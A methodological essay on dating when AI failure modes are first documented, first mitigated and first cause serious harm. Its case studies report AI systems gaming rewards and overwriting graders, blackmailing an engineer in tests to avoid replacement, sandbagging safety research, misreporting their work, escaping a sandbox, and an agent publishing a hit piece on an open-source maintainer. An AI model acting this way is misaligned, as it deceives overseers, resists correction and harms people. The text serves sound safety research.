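# Dating the first documentation, first mitigation and first serious incident of AI failures

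## The three dates and the intervals between them

A failure mode is a kind of unwanted behaviour or weakness that can recur in different AI systems and settings. One example is sycophancy, in which chatbots flatter their users at the expense of the truth. Another is prompt injection, in which assistants that read web pages or email obey commands that a stranger has planted in the text.

Three dates matter in the history of a failure mode: when somebody first describes it (first documentation), when somebody first takes a measure against it (first mitigation), and when it first does grave harm, if it ever does (first serious incident). The lead time is the interval from first documentation to first serious incident, which is roughly how much warning people had. These dates are hard to establish because each depends on a rule for what counts and on which records have survived.

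### Why lead times matter

Several AI developers have built their safety plans on the expectation that small failures will come before large ones. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI writes that it once pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, as a sudden leap from toy problems to world-changing ones. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and so sees learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe.

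Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), states the assumption more exactly: general capabilities grow fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computing power, data and research effort increase. If that holds, developers can test their methods as they go, learn which of their beliefs were wrong, and build defences for the next level of capability before any system reaches it. The Bumpers plan, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, likewise rests on the hypothesis that people can probably detect serious misalignment (an AI acting against its developers' intentions) before it causes unrecoverable harm.

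All of this requires time between the weak failure and the dangerous one. There is little historical evidence on whether that time exists, and past lead times are part of it.

The evidence is indirect, though. Google DeepMind's assumption is about inputs such as computing power and research effort, and the plan explicitly makes no such assumption about calendar time. Lead times are measured in days and months. If research speeds up, the same progress will take fewer months, and lead times from slower years will overstate future warning times.

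There is also no guarantee that the weak version arrives first. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) examines the "safety buffer", the hoped-for gap between a warning sign in testing and the dangerous ability itself. A better technique for drawing abilities out of a model could make both appear at once, leaving no gap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is also unclear whether episodes such as an early chatbot's threats to blackmail and expose a user foreshadow more harmful behaviour.

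Even a real warning helps only people who can act on it in time. Nine months is enough for a repair that takes a week but not for one that takes two years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that testers may correctly identify a danger while those in charge fail to stop the system's release, which is a good reason to date the mitigation separately.

### What each date refers to

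First documentation is the earliest record that describes the failure mode, under a stated rule for which records count. One researcher may accept only published papers, while another may also accept forum posts or a company's internal bug reports. Accepting more kinds of record can only move the date earlier or leave it unchanged, so a date means little without its rule. The record can describe a failure that has not yet harmed anyone. A researcher who shows on a test machine that an assistant can leak passwords has documented a demonstrated capability, which becomes realised harm when the failure hurts a real person or organisation.

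The first mitigation is the earliest measure meant to reduce the failure. Its date should be labelled as when the measure was proposed, shipped or shown to work, because a defence described in a paper has no protective effect until someone installs it, and even then it may do very little.

A serious incident is an event in which the failure caused harm at or above a stated severity threshold (where to set the threshold is a large, separate question). If an AI system could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so, the situation is a hazard and does not count as a serious incident, however alarming it looks.

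The evidence for these dates comes from many sources, including system cards and incident databases. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. An incident database collects reports of AI harms and near-harms, usually from public sources such as press reports and legal allegations. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain that the database they help run is built this way.

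### The three intervals

Write D for the date of first documentation, M for first mitigation and I for the first serious incident. Then:

- lead time = I − D
- time to mitigation = M − D
- margin = I − M

The lead time is the sum of the other two intervals, since I − D = (M − D) + (I − M). A long lead time can therefore hide a slow response. If a failure had a lead time of three years and the first mitigation came two years and eleven months after the first documentation, the margin was one month.

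All three can be negative, and the minus sign means something different in each case.

A negative lead time means serious harm came before any qualifying description of the failure. The first documentation may then be just an account of the accident.

A negative time to mitigation usually means that somebody knew about the failure before the first record that counts under the documentation rule, since nobody can aim a measure at a failure they don't know about. For example, a developer might find a flaw, repair it quietly and write it up a month later. If only public records count, the fix comes before the documentation. A researcher who gets a negative value should look for an earlier record.

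A negative margin means that the serious incident came before the first measure. A positive margin means that the measure came first but did not prevent the incident, perhaps because it existed only as a proposal, was missing from the product that the people harmed were using, or did not work.

A documented failure with no known serious incident by the end of a study (a censored case) has no lead time yet, and recording it as zero would be a mistake. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) follow the same principle for software vulnerabilities, whose corresponding dates are disclosure, patch and first exploitation. When a date is missing, they treat any interval that depends on it as unavailable or still running.

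### Event dates and record dates

The event date is the day something happened. The record date is the day someone made or published a surviving record of it. The two dates may be a few hours apart for a car crash, but years apart for an algorithm that wrongly refuses people benefits.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI incident's start date, the day the harm began, from its record date, the date under which a database lists it. Most of its rules for the start date are exclusions. A product's release does not count, nor does a demonstration, a flaw that nobody exploited, a lawsuit or the publication date of a news article. For a wrongful arrest after a false face match, the start date is the day of the arrest. If a source states only that the harm had been going on "since at least November 2019", the coder enters November 2019 with a flag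 meaning "no later than".

Some harms have no clear start date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped to brand families as fraudsters, and Paeth and colleagues find it unclear when the discriminatory components entered the process. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the question of when an incident begins and ends as unsolved. A researcher can still date such a case by giving a range and stating what the range refers to.

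The recorded date of first documentation can also be later than the event. The event is when somebody first wrote the failure down in a form that the rule accepts. The record is the oldest copy anyone has found, and an older one may be in an archive nobody has searched.

### A record gives only a latest possible date

If a newspaper accurately reports an injury on 10 June, the injury happened on or before 10 June, but the report alone does not show how long before. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy base their whole method on this reasoning. They treat the date of an accurate record as an upper bound on the date of the event, so the earliest accurate record gives the tightest bound available. They keep using the earliest record even when a later one is stronger evidence that the event took place, because the later record does not date the event more precisely.

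The date on a document may not be accurate for everything in it, because documents can change after publication. If a security advisory from 2024 gains a paragraph on a new flaw in 2026, anyone who relies on the date at the top will place the disclosure two years too early. The same can happen with any web page whose owner edits it without marking the change.

A lead time has a record at each end, so it carries two errors. Let *d* be the number of days by which the oldest known description trails the true first documentation, and *i* the number of days by which the incident's record trails the incident. Neither can be negative if the records are accurate. Then:

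true lead time = recorded lead time + *d* − *i*

The recorded lead time is too long if news of the incident came late, and too short if an earlier description was overlooked. It is therefore a maximum if the documentation date is certain (*d* = 0) and a minimum if the incident date is certain (*i* = 0). If both dates are uncertain, the recorded lead time could be too long or too short, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

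### A worked example

In an invented case, a company sells hospitals a tool that turns doctors' dictation into written notes, and the tool sometimes adds a drug dose that nobody dictated. A user describes the problem on a forum in March 2024. The company ships a filter against it in October 2024. In January 2025 a newspaper reports that a wrong dose has put a patient in intensive care, but does not give the date of the injury.

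The dates give a lead time of about ten months. Because they specify only the month, the interval could be anywhere from 276 days (31 March 2024 to 1 January 2025) to 336 days (1 March 2024 to 31 January 2025).

Now suppose better records turn up. A hospital inquiry finds that the patient received the dose in August 2024. Later, a court case reveals an internal company ticket from November 2023 that describes the same fault, and internal records count under the documentation rule.

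| Records in hand | Lead time (I − D) | Time to mitigation (M − D) | Margin (I − M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post, filter, newspaper report | 10 months (276 to 336 days) | 7 months (184 to 244 days) | 3 months (62 to 122 days) |
| With the inquiry's date for the injury | 5 months (123 to 183 days) | 7 months (184 to 244 days) | −2 months (−91 to −31 days) |
| With the internal ticket as well | 9 months (245 to 304 days) | 11 months (306 to 365 days) | −2 months (−91 to −31 days) |

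The incident date was initially five months too late and the documentation date four months too late. These errors happened to nearly cancel, so correcting them changed the lead time by only one month. The margin changed by about five months. In the first set of records, the filter came about three months before the injury, and in the final set it came about two months after.

The ranges in the table reflect only the imprecision of dates known to the month. They don't account for undiscovered records, which is why the final lead time of 245 to 304 days could fall partly outside the first range of 276 to 336 days. When two dates fall in the same 31-day month, their order is unknown and the range is −30 to +30 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy similarly treat pairs that share a day as an interval from −1 to +1 day rather than a measured zero.

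### When two cases are the same failure

The forum post and the company ticket both described invented drug doses, so they clearly concern the same problem. Real cases are seldom this similar, so a researcher needs an identity rule, which is a rule for deciding whether an early case and a later one are examples of the same failure mode.

If the rule covers only dictation tools that add doses nobody spoke, the first documentation is the ticket of November 2023. A broader rule, covering any AI model that adds fluent content with no basis in its input, would move the first documentation back to the earliest paper on, for example, invented details in machine-written summaries, perhaps years before the dictation tool existed.

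However, a broader rule does not always lengthen the lead time, because it also admits more incidents, and one of those may be earlier than the injury in the hospital. Broadening the rule can make both dates earlier but never later, so the lead time grows if the documentation date moves further and shrinks if the incident date does. Researchers should apply equally broad rules to both, because a broad rule for documentation and a narrow one for incidents can make almost any failure look as if it was documented years before its first serious incident.

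Paeth and colleagues describe a narrow rule that the AI Incident Database uses to group incidents. The database classes an incident as a "variant" of a known one if it shares the same causes, produces similar harms and involves the same AI systems. This rule suits editors who face hundreds of near-identical reports, but it is probably too strict for measuring lead times, because a warning about one company's product would never count as a warning about another's.

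How broad the rule should be depends on what the lead time is for. If the purpose is to judge whether early failures leave time for a repair, the early and late cases should share a mechanism, not just look similar, so that work on one would have helped with the other. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, says that developers have already met misaligned models, but only "the easy version", which wrote out their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. A more capable model might hide them. A record of the openly misaligned models starts the lead time for this later problem if the rule covers all misaligned behaviour, but not if it requires the misalignment to be hard to detect.

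## Papers, preprints and forum posts as evidence of first documentation

Published writing is the natural place to look for a first documentation, since anyone can search it and most of it carries a date. But a researcher still has to decide which text counts. There are at least five defensible choices:

- the first theoretical prediction of the failure
- the first empirical demonstration
- the first demonstration in the kind of system that later failed
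- the first text to use the present name
- the first peer-reviewed paper

These rules give dates decades apart for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure, as when a coding model rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. The rules would give the same date for a failure if one person had discovered, named and published it all at once.

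### From EURISKO to current models

Around 1980 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO, a program that invented its own heuristics (rules of thumb) and rated the usefulness of each from 0 to 1000. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics the program made, H59, quickly reached 999, and at first nobody could see why. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

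The same paragraph describes the repair. The heuristics could rewrite any part of the program, including any safeguard, so Lenat moved a small amount of code to where the rest of the system could not change it. The first documentation and the first mitigation therefore have the same publication date, although Lenat must have made the repair earlier.

Lenat doesn't say when H59 appeared. The project began in 1976, which leaves a window of about seven years, but the numbering of the heuristics may narrow it. Lenat added H61 to H63 by hand in a batch of concepts for a war game, and two other concepts in that batch are stamped as created on 4 June 1981. If the numbers ran in order, H59 probably existed by that summer, two years before the article.

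The next case comes from computer graphics, where Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world, keeping those that swam or walked best. Some exploited an error in the simulated physics and moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles. Sims reported this in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, published in July 1994, and drew the general lesson that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bugs in their simulation.

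Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and shaping means giving small extra rewards along the way. With one such extra reward, the program rode in a loop and collected it repeatedly. The paper's abstract does not mention the loop, so a search of abstracts would miss it.

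A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) already referred to "well-known 'bugs'" in shaping. It showed that they come from bonuses of the wrong mathematical form. In the simplest version of the safe form, each state *s* has a value Φ(*s*), such as its closeness to the goal, and a move from *s* to *s′* earns Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). The rider then gains by approaching the goal and loses the same amount by moving back away, so a full circle earns nothing.

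The best-known case is a program trained on the racing game CoastRunners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described on 21 December 2016. The game awards points for hitting targets and none for progress round the course. The program found a lagoon where its boat could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored on average 20% more than human players. The post cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research paper from the same year that discusses the problem under the name "reward hacking", so the paper must be older than the post.

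On 2 April 2018, Krakovna gathered about 30 such cases in a blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Her list made the old examples far easier to find.

Publicised cases of reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering) cheating on tasks go back to late 2024. Some of the most detailed evidence is in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (5 June 2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks and in every run on one research task. In one case, o3 replaced the function that graded its code with one that always reported success.

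Rogero (2026) reviews more recent evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one coding benchmark. Transluce, a research group, judged that nearly 2% of the transcripts it examined from real coding sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential misconduct, such as lying about whether the work had succeeded. It is still unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. In two of three comparisons that Rogero cites, they generally did, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. In the third, more capable models cheated less often.

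A July 2026 study by Axel Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, examined the narrower question of whether a model favours its grader as such. They trained o3 to believe that its grader preferred one thing and its users and developers another, then observed whose preference it followed. It strongly favoured the grader, and more so the further its original training had progressed.

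In the same month, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. According to Rogero, the models were apparently trying to cheat on tests.

### How the start date moves

The Hugging Face attacks can serve as a provisional end point, leaving aside whether they were severe enough to count as a serious incident. The table shows how much the identity rule alone changes the start date. The first row starts in 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it as a target.

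| What counts as the same failure | Earliest record found | Date | Interval to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any measure that stops working once it becomes a target | Goodhart's law | 1975 | 51 years |
| A program that raises its own score without doing the task | Lenat | 1983 | 43 years |
| The same, in a simulated body | Sims | July 1994 | 32 years |
| The same, in a system trained by reinforcement learning | Randløv and Alstrøm | 1998 | 28 years |
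| The same, in a video game | OpenAI | 21 December 2016 | 9 years 7 months |
| A reasoning model that cheats on its task | publicised cases | late 2024 | about 20 months |
| A model that cheats and, when asked, admits that the user did not want this | METR | 5 June 2025 | 13 months |
| A model that sides with its grader against users and developers | Højmark and colleagues | 21 July 2026 | below zero, by days |

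The last row is negative because the preprint has the same date as OpenAI's public notice of the attacks, and the attacks came before the notice.

The long intervals at the top are not lead times yet, because an equally broad rule for incidents would include earlier harms. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) cites 2020 research reporting that YouTube's pursuit of watch time harmed user satisfaction. If that harm counts as a serious incident, the 43 years in the second row shrink to at most 37. The top row also covers people gaming an official target, which almost certainly caused serious harm before 1975, so its lead time would be negative.

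### The case for each rule, and its characteristic error

A theoretical prediction is attractive as first documentation because it can precede any accident and shows that people could have reasoned their way to the danger. But a sufficiently general prediction covers almost everything. A programmer can learn from Goodhart's law that scores are risky, but not that the program might overwrite its own grader.

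Theory can also come late. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which gave a formal account of when a stand-in reward is safe, appeared in 2022, 39 years after H59. It calls a pair of reward functions "unhackable" if doing better on one never means doing worse on the other. Across all possible strategies, including those that choose at random, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the functions is constant, meaning that it gives every strategy the same score and so provides nothing to learn from.

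Demonstrations are harder to dismiss because someone observed the failure, but a demonstration in a toy system may concern a different problem from the one seen in later systems. METR argues that older cases could be explained by a lack of understanding, because the CoastRunners program did not know what a boat race was and so could not have known that it was cheating. But when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs, and telling it not to reward hack only reduced this to 14 of 20.

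Comparing remedies is one way to test whether the early and late cases share a mechanism. For the boat, OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, human feedback, and practice on many games so that the program would pick up common sense. Modern language models get something close to all three, and they still cheat. Lenat put the scoring code out of his program's reach, and METR's tests needed the same protection when o3 tampered with them. By this test, Lenat's program from the early 1980s was a better warning about o3 than the boat was.

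The rule requiring a demonstration in the same kind of system avoids much of this argument and gives the date that matters most to an engineer repairing a particular product. But "kind" can be defined so narrowly that every failure counts as new. If the kind is "agents that break into another company's servers to find test answers", the first documentation may be the report of the Hugging Face attacks.

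Dating a failure by the first use of its name mostly dates vocabulary, though the rule is the easiest to apply and a name does let newcomers look the problem up. A search for "reward hacking" alone would miss sources that use other terms. Lenat wrote of "finessing" the evaluation mechanism. A video on Sims's website, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes outtakes in which the creatures found "unexpected methods of cheating". OpenAI used the term "faulty reward functions", and DeepMind (2020) used "specification gaming".

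The meaning of a name also changes over time. METR uses "reward hacking" for any cheating on its tests, but notes that the tests give the model no reward. The cheating is evidence of what the model learned in training.

Peer review gives some assurance of quality and usually a fixed text. For reward hacking, requiring it excludes little of the early evidence, because Lenat published in a journal, but it excludes much of the later evidence, since both the boat example and METR's findings first appeared as web posts. Reviewers also focus mainly on a paper's central claims. H59 takes up one paragraph of a 38-page article, so its publication there is weak evidence that anyone checked it.

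### Finding the date of a text

Researchers often post a preprint, a public draft, before peer review and then revise it, so a paper may exist in several versions. Rogero's bibliography lists *EvilGenie*, a study of cheating by coding models, as posted on 26 November 2025 and revised on 17 May 2026. If a result appears only in the revision, its record date is 172 days later than the date at the head of the entry. A reader can check this by looking for the passage in the first version.

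Lenat's journal articles followed technical reports such as *The Nature of Heuristics*, written at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, and one of those reports could contain an account of H59. Many reports of that age survive only as scans. In the searchable text of Lenat's 1983 article, stray spaces split many words, so a search for an exact phrase can fail even when the phrase is there.

Forum posts are less stable. Kokotajlo (2025) shared METR's post on the forum LessWrong on 9 June 2025, four days after METR published it. The forum page is headed *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models*, but its address contains METR's original title, and an administrator later copied in the opening paragraphs of METR's post. A date for METR's finding taken from the forum is therefore four days late. That error is trivial over 43 years but not over a lead time of two weeks.

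Duplicates cause a similar error. A second copy of Krakovna's list went up on a forum as *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and a commenter there asked whether to delete it. It stayed up, but if someone deletes the older of two copies, the remaining one gives too late a date. Readers also added about 20 examples to the list's original 30 within a couple of years, so the date of April 2018 applies to the list, not to any particular entry.

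Web archives can help date text on pages that were later edited or deleted. A saved copy proves that the text existed by the day it was captured. Archives save many pages rarely or never, so a missing copy doesn't prove that the text didn't exist. If a post has been deleted and no archive has a copy, replies that quote it may be the only evidence left, and they date only the words they quote.

Later databases repeat these dates. The AI Incident Database's entry for the boat, *Incident 65*, gives 22 December 2016 in one field and an estimated date of 21 December in another. Both dates are based on OpenAI's post. The boat circled on some earlier day, which nobody recorded publicly.

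### Hindsight and legend

People who already know about a failure tend to see it everywhere in older texts. Writing down the elements of the identity rule and looking for each one in the original wording helps guard against this. For reward hacking, the elements might be a score, a system that raises it, and a task left undone. Lenat's description of H59 includes all three, and he calls its trick a "generic type", so he saw that it could recur.

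The next paragraph of his article describes another odd heuristic, according to which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. EURISKO deleted that heuristic among the first, which ended the problem. The episode should not be included in the history of reward hacking because nothing in it involves gaming a score, though someone could easily present it today as an early case of an AI system sabotaging itself.

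Retellings add to the problem by changing details. OpenAI wrote that the boat hit targets, which were part of the game's ordinary scoring. DeepMind described them as green blocks that earn a shaping reward, and Rogero described them as powerups. These differences are harmless here, but they would matter if the identity rule depended on whether the flawed reward came from the game or from the people training the program.

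Some famous early cases may never have happened. In one story, a neural network trained to spot tanks in photographs learned to recognise the weather instead, because the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, argued that the story was probably invented, partly because its earliest known source, from 1992, already treated it as legend. In an update dated 1 October 2017, the author added that a reader's comment had identified a possible origin in a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall, which moved the candidate date back 28 years. Because the update is dated, later readers can see when the candidate date changed.

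The tank story could also affect the date for reward hacking. Rogero counts as reward hacking a 2018 case in which a model trained to find pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise hospitals with many pneumonia patients. Under a definition that wide, a true tank story from 1964 would be the earliest case, 19 years before EURISKO. But the 1964 paper is only a possible source for the story, which makes it weak evidence, and its date should not be used in any calculation until somebody matches the paper to the story.

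### Which rule for which question

If the question is whether researchers *could* have known about a failure, the earliest public demonstration sets the date, however obscure it was. For reward hacking in the broad sense, that date is 1983 or earlier.

Whether they *should* have known is harder to judge, because it depends on how easily a competent person would have come across the problem. Specialists in reinforcement learning have little excuse for not knowing after 1999, when Ng and colleagues called such bugs well known. For the rest of the field, a more reasonable date is 2016 to 2018, when the boat example and Krakovna's list made the problem hard to miss.

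Neither date shows that a particular developer had been told. Showing that requires evidence of receipt, such as a reply, a meeting or the developer's own writing. OpenAI knew about the general problem by December 2016, when it published the boat example. It knew about o3's cheating by 5 June 2025, because by then it had run METR's detector on past o3 queries and sent back examples. Private messages to a developer also count, even when the public learns of them much later, as happened with prompt injection. A developer's own system card may contain the first description of a failure.

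Someone measuring how long engineers had to repair a specific product should start from the first demonstration of the failure in the same kind of system, and should decide what counts as the same kind before looking at the dates.

The peer-reviewed and named literature is better evidence of how long a field has treated a problem as a research subject than of when the problem was first documented. That period can be surprisingly short. In January 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* still found little systematic work on when reward hacking occurs or how to detect it early, almost four decades after Lenat described it and built a defence against it.

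## System cards and internal company records

Developers see many failures before anyone else can, because they test a model for weeks or months before release and keep logs of what it does. They publish some of their findings in the system card released with the model, but the rest stay in internal reports, messages and transcripts, sometimes permanently.

### What a system card dates

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, according to Ekonom's *Umělá inteligence se brání svému smazání a snaží se vydírat provozovatele*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) came out with the models. For any failure first described in the card, 22 May is the public documentation date. Testers saw the failure on or before that date. Anthropic ran tests throughout finetuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and the card rarely gives the day of a result.

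Other details sometimes narrow the window. The models' training data ran to March 2025, so testers probably examined the finetuned versions sometime in the 82 days between 1 March and the release.

A card can also mix findings about different versions of a model. Most results in the May 2025 card come from the released version, but Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined an early snapshot and found it more inclined to scheme than any other model it had studied. Anthropic also reports that early candidates would readily help plan terrorist attacks when prompted. Anthropic's fixes included restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. As with Lenat's account of EURISKO, the failure and its first mitigation have the same publication date, though the failure must have come first.

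Developers may revise a card after publishing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026 and lists corrections made the next day. One correction removed a quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who had worked from the first version could have attributed the quotation to Mythos Preview.

Other records then use the system card's date. The AI Incident Database lists a case in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of a sandbox exploit (a way out of its isolated test environment) on public websites. The entry's incident date is 7 April 2026, the day the card was published, but the event happened during testing, so it was probably earlier.

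Companies normally don't publish a system card for a model they never release. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and the public learned why from a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* summarises that report. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it had also become better at finishing difficult tasks.

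Risk reports fill part of this gap. A risk report assesses the danger from a company's models over a period, so it doesn't have to wait for a release. Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026 covered the time up to 15 July and disclosed an internal model that the company had no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's pilot report (2025) gave both an evidence cutoff, 20 August, and a completion date, 26 October, which is unusually helpful because it shows that the evidence was at least 67 days old when the report was finished. But the public versions also have gaps, as when Anthropic withheld some passages of a later risk report from the public and offered them to technical staff and some outside reviewers.

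### When a missing mention means absence

The first system card in a series to mention a failure usually dates the test rather than the start of the failure. Anthropic's May 2025 card was its first with a broad alignment assessment, a set of tests for such things as hidden goals, deception and sabotage. The card reported that earlier models also resorted to blackmail in a noticeable fraction of runs. Those models had the failure when they were released, but their cards had no comparable assessment in which to report it.

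A single card can have gaps too. Anthropic focused its assessment on Opus 4 and ran most of the tests only on that model. If the card reports a failure only for Opus 4, Anthropic may not have tested Sonnet 4 for it.

OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mostly compares the new models with the previous one. The card reports that the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and that they were easier to jailbreak (to talk out of their safety training) before OpenAI adjusted them. Such comparisons are better for dating a change between two releases than for dating the start of a failure, because "similar to the previous model" can mean that an old failure is still there, and the reader has to trace it back through earlier cards. The card also has a section on internal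 deployment, which covers OpenAI's own use of the models and its controls on that use. Anthropic's 2025 card lists a survey of internal model use but no such section.

A competitor can also document a failure that is missing from the developer's system card. In 2025 Anthropic ran its own tests on several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI ran its own tests on Anthropic's models.

A researcher can reasonably treat an unreported failure as absent if the developer tested the released version in a way that would have exposed it and would have published the result either way. The test also needs enough runs, because a failure that occurs with probability *p* in each independent run has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of never appearing in *n* runs.

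Some failures are so rare in real use that tests can easily miss them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes put less effort into safety research without saying so. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that the model's recorded reasoning contained an explicit decision to do this in 0.25% of OpenAI staff's safety-related tasks. At that rate, 300 test runs would have a 47% chance of missing the behaviour, and it would take about 1,200 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

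Even many test runs without a failure may not show that a model is free of it, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI reported more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. For most older system cards, the right entry for a failure the card doesn't mention is "not tested".

### Coercion in tests

The May 2025 card includes a finding about coercion by AI agents (AI systems that act through tools such as email). Coercion here means threatening or harming a person to make them change a decision.

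Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at an invented company, with access to emails. The emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said its successor was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the successor's values differed.

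Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. Given other options, the model strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% figure is therefore almost useless for estimating how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. This limitation matters less for dating first documentation, which requires only one clear demonstration.

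A follow-up study in June 2025 extended the test to 16 models from several developers. According to the highlights reproduced in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, each model had a harmless business goal, sensitive information and the power to send emails without approval. It then faced either replacement or a conflict between its goal and the company's plans. Models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% among leading models in one version of the test. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic again stressed that it had deliberately limited the models' choices.

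The study changes the documentation date if a failure must be demonstrated in the same kind of model. The date is May 2025 for a Claude model and June for most of the others.

In October 2025, O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* expressed doubt that anyone had seen such behaviour outside research, but there was a possible case four months later.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an AI agent called "MJ Rathbun" submitted a small speed improvement to the project (pull request 31132; Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires that a human understand any new code.

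Shambaugh described what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post preserved in the AI Incident Database. The agent looked through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It then linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected code. Later it posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. The database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the incident to 11 February 2026, the same date as in the web address of the agent's post.

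The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. He rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. He denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, apologised to Shambaugh, and did not explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

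He also released the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, he could not say when some of these lines were added to the file, which the agent could edit.

The date of the attack is well established, but the account of its cause rests mainly on the operator's anonymous statement. His account is plausible, and Shambaugh believes that the agent probably acted without an order, but nobody outside can check it. In the copy held by Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a line among his denials reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. 404 Media was sceptical of the wider excitement about such agents, and pointed to human activity passed off as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a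 social network for agents to which the operator had connected his.

The press coverage also needs checking, because a news report can give the correct date and still contain false quotations. Ars Technica retracted its article on the attack because it contained AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never written.

### Whether the test was a warning of the attack

There are 265 days between 22 May 2025 and 11 February 2026. That interval is meaningful only if we judge that the test and the attack show the same failure and that the attack was serious.

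| Element | Blackmail test | Matplotlib case |
|---|---|---|
| A person's decision blocks the agent | The engineer will replace it | The maintainer rejects its code |
| The agent uses personal information | From emails it was given | From its own searches |
| It makes a conditional threat | Yes | No, it published at once |
| Human instructions push it that way | To consider its long-term goals | Not to stand down; the operator denies ordering the post |
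| A real person suffers | No | Yes |

The matplotlib case does not count as blackmail, as the third row shows, because the agent had no secret to hold over Shambaugh and offered him no bargain. The two cases do match if the failure mode is defined as an agent attacking a person to overcome that person's decision. Shambaugh himself connected them, and described the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

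A rule that a human must approve any message before it goes out would have stopped both the blackmail and the attack, but retraining might not have. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that it had fixed the blackmail behaviour (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Maybe me too'*), and it traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). That fix could have prevented the attack only if it had reached a Claude model by February and the agent was running on that model at the time. Nobody has established which model wrote the post.

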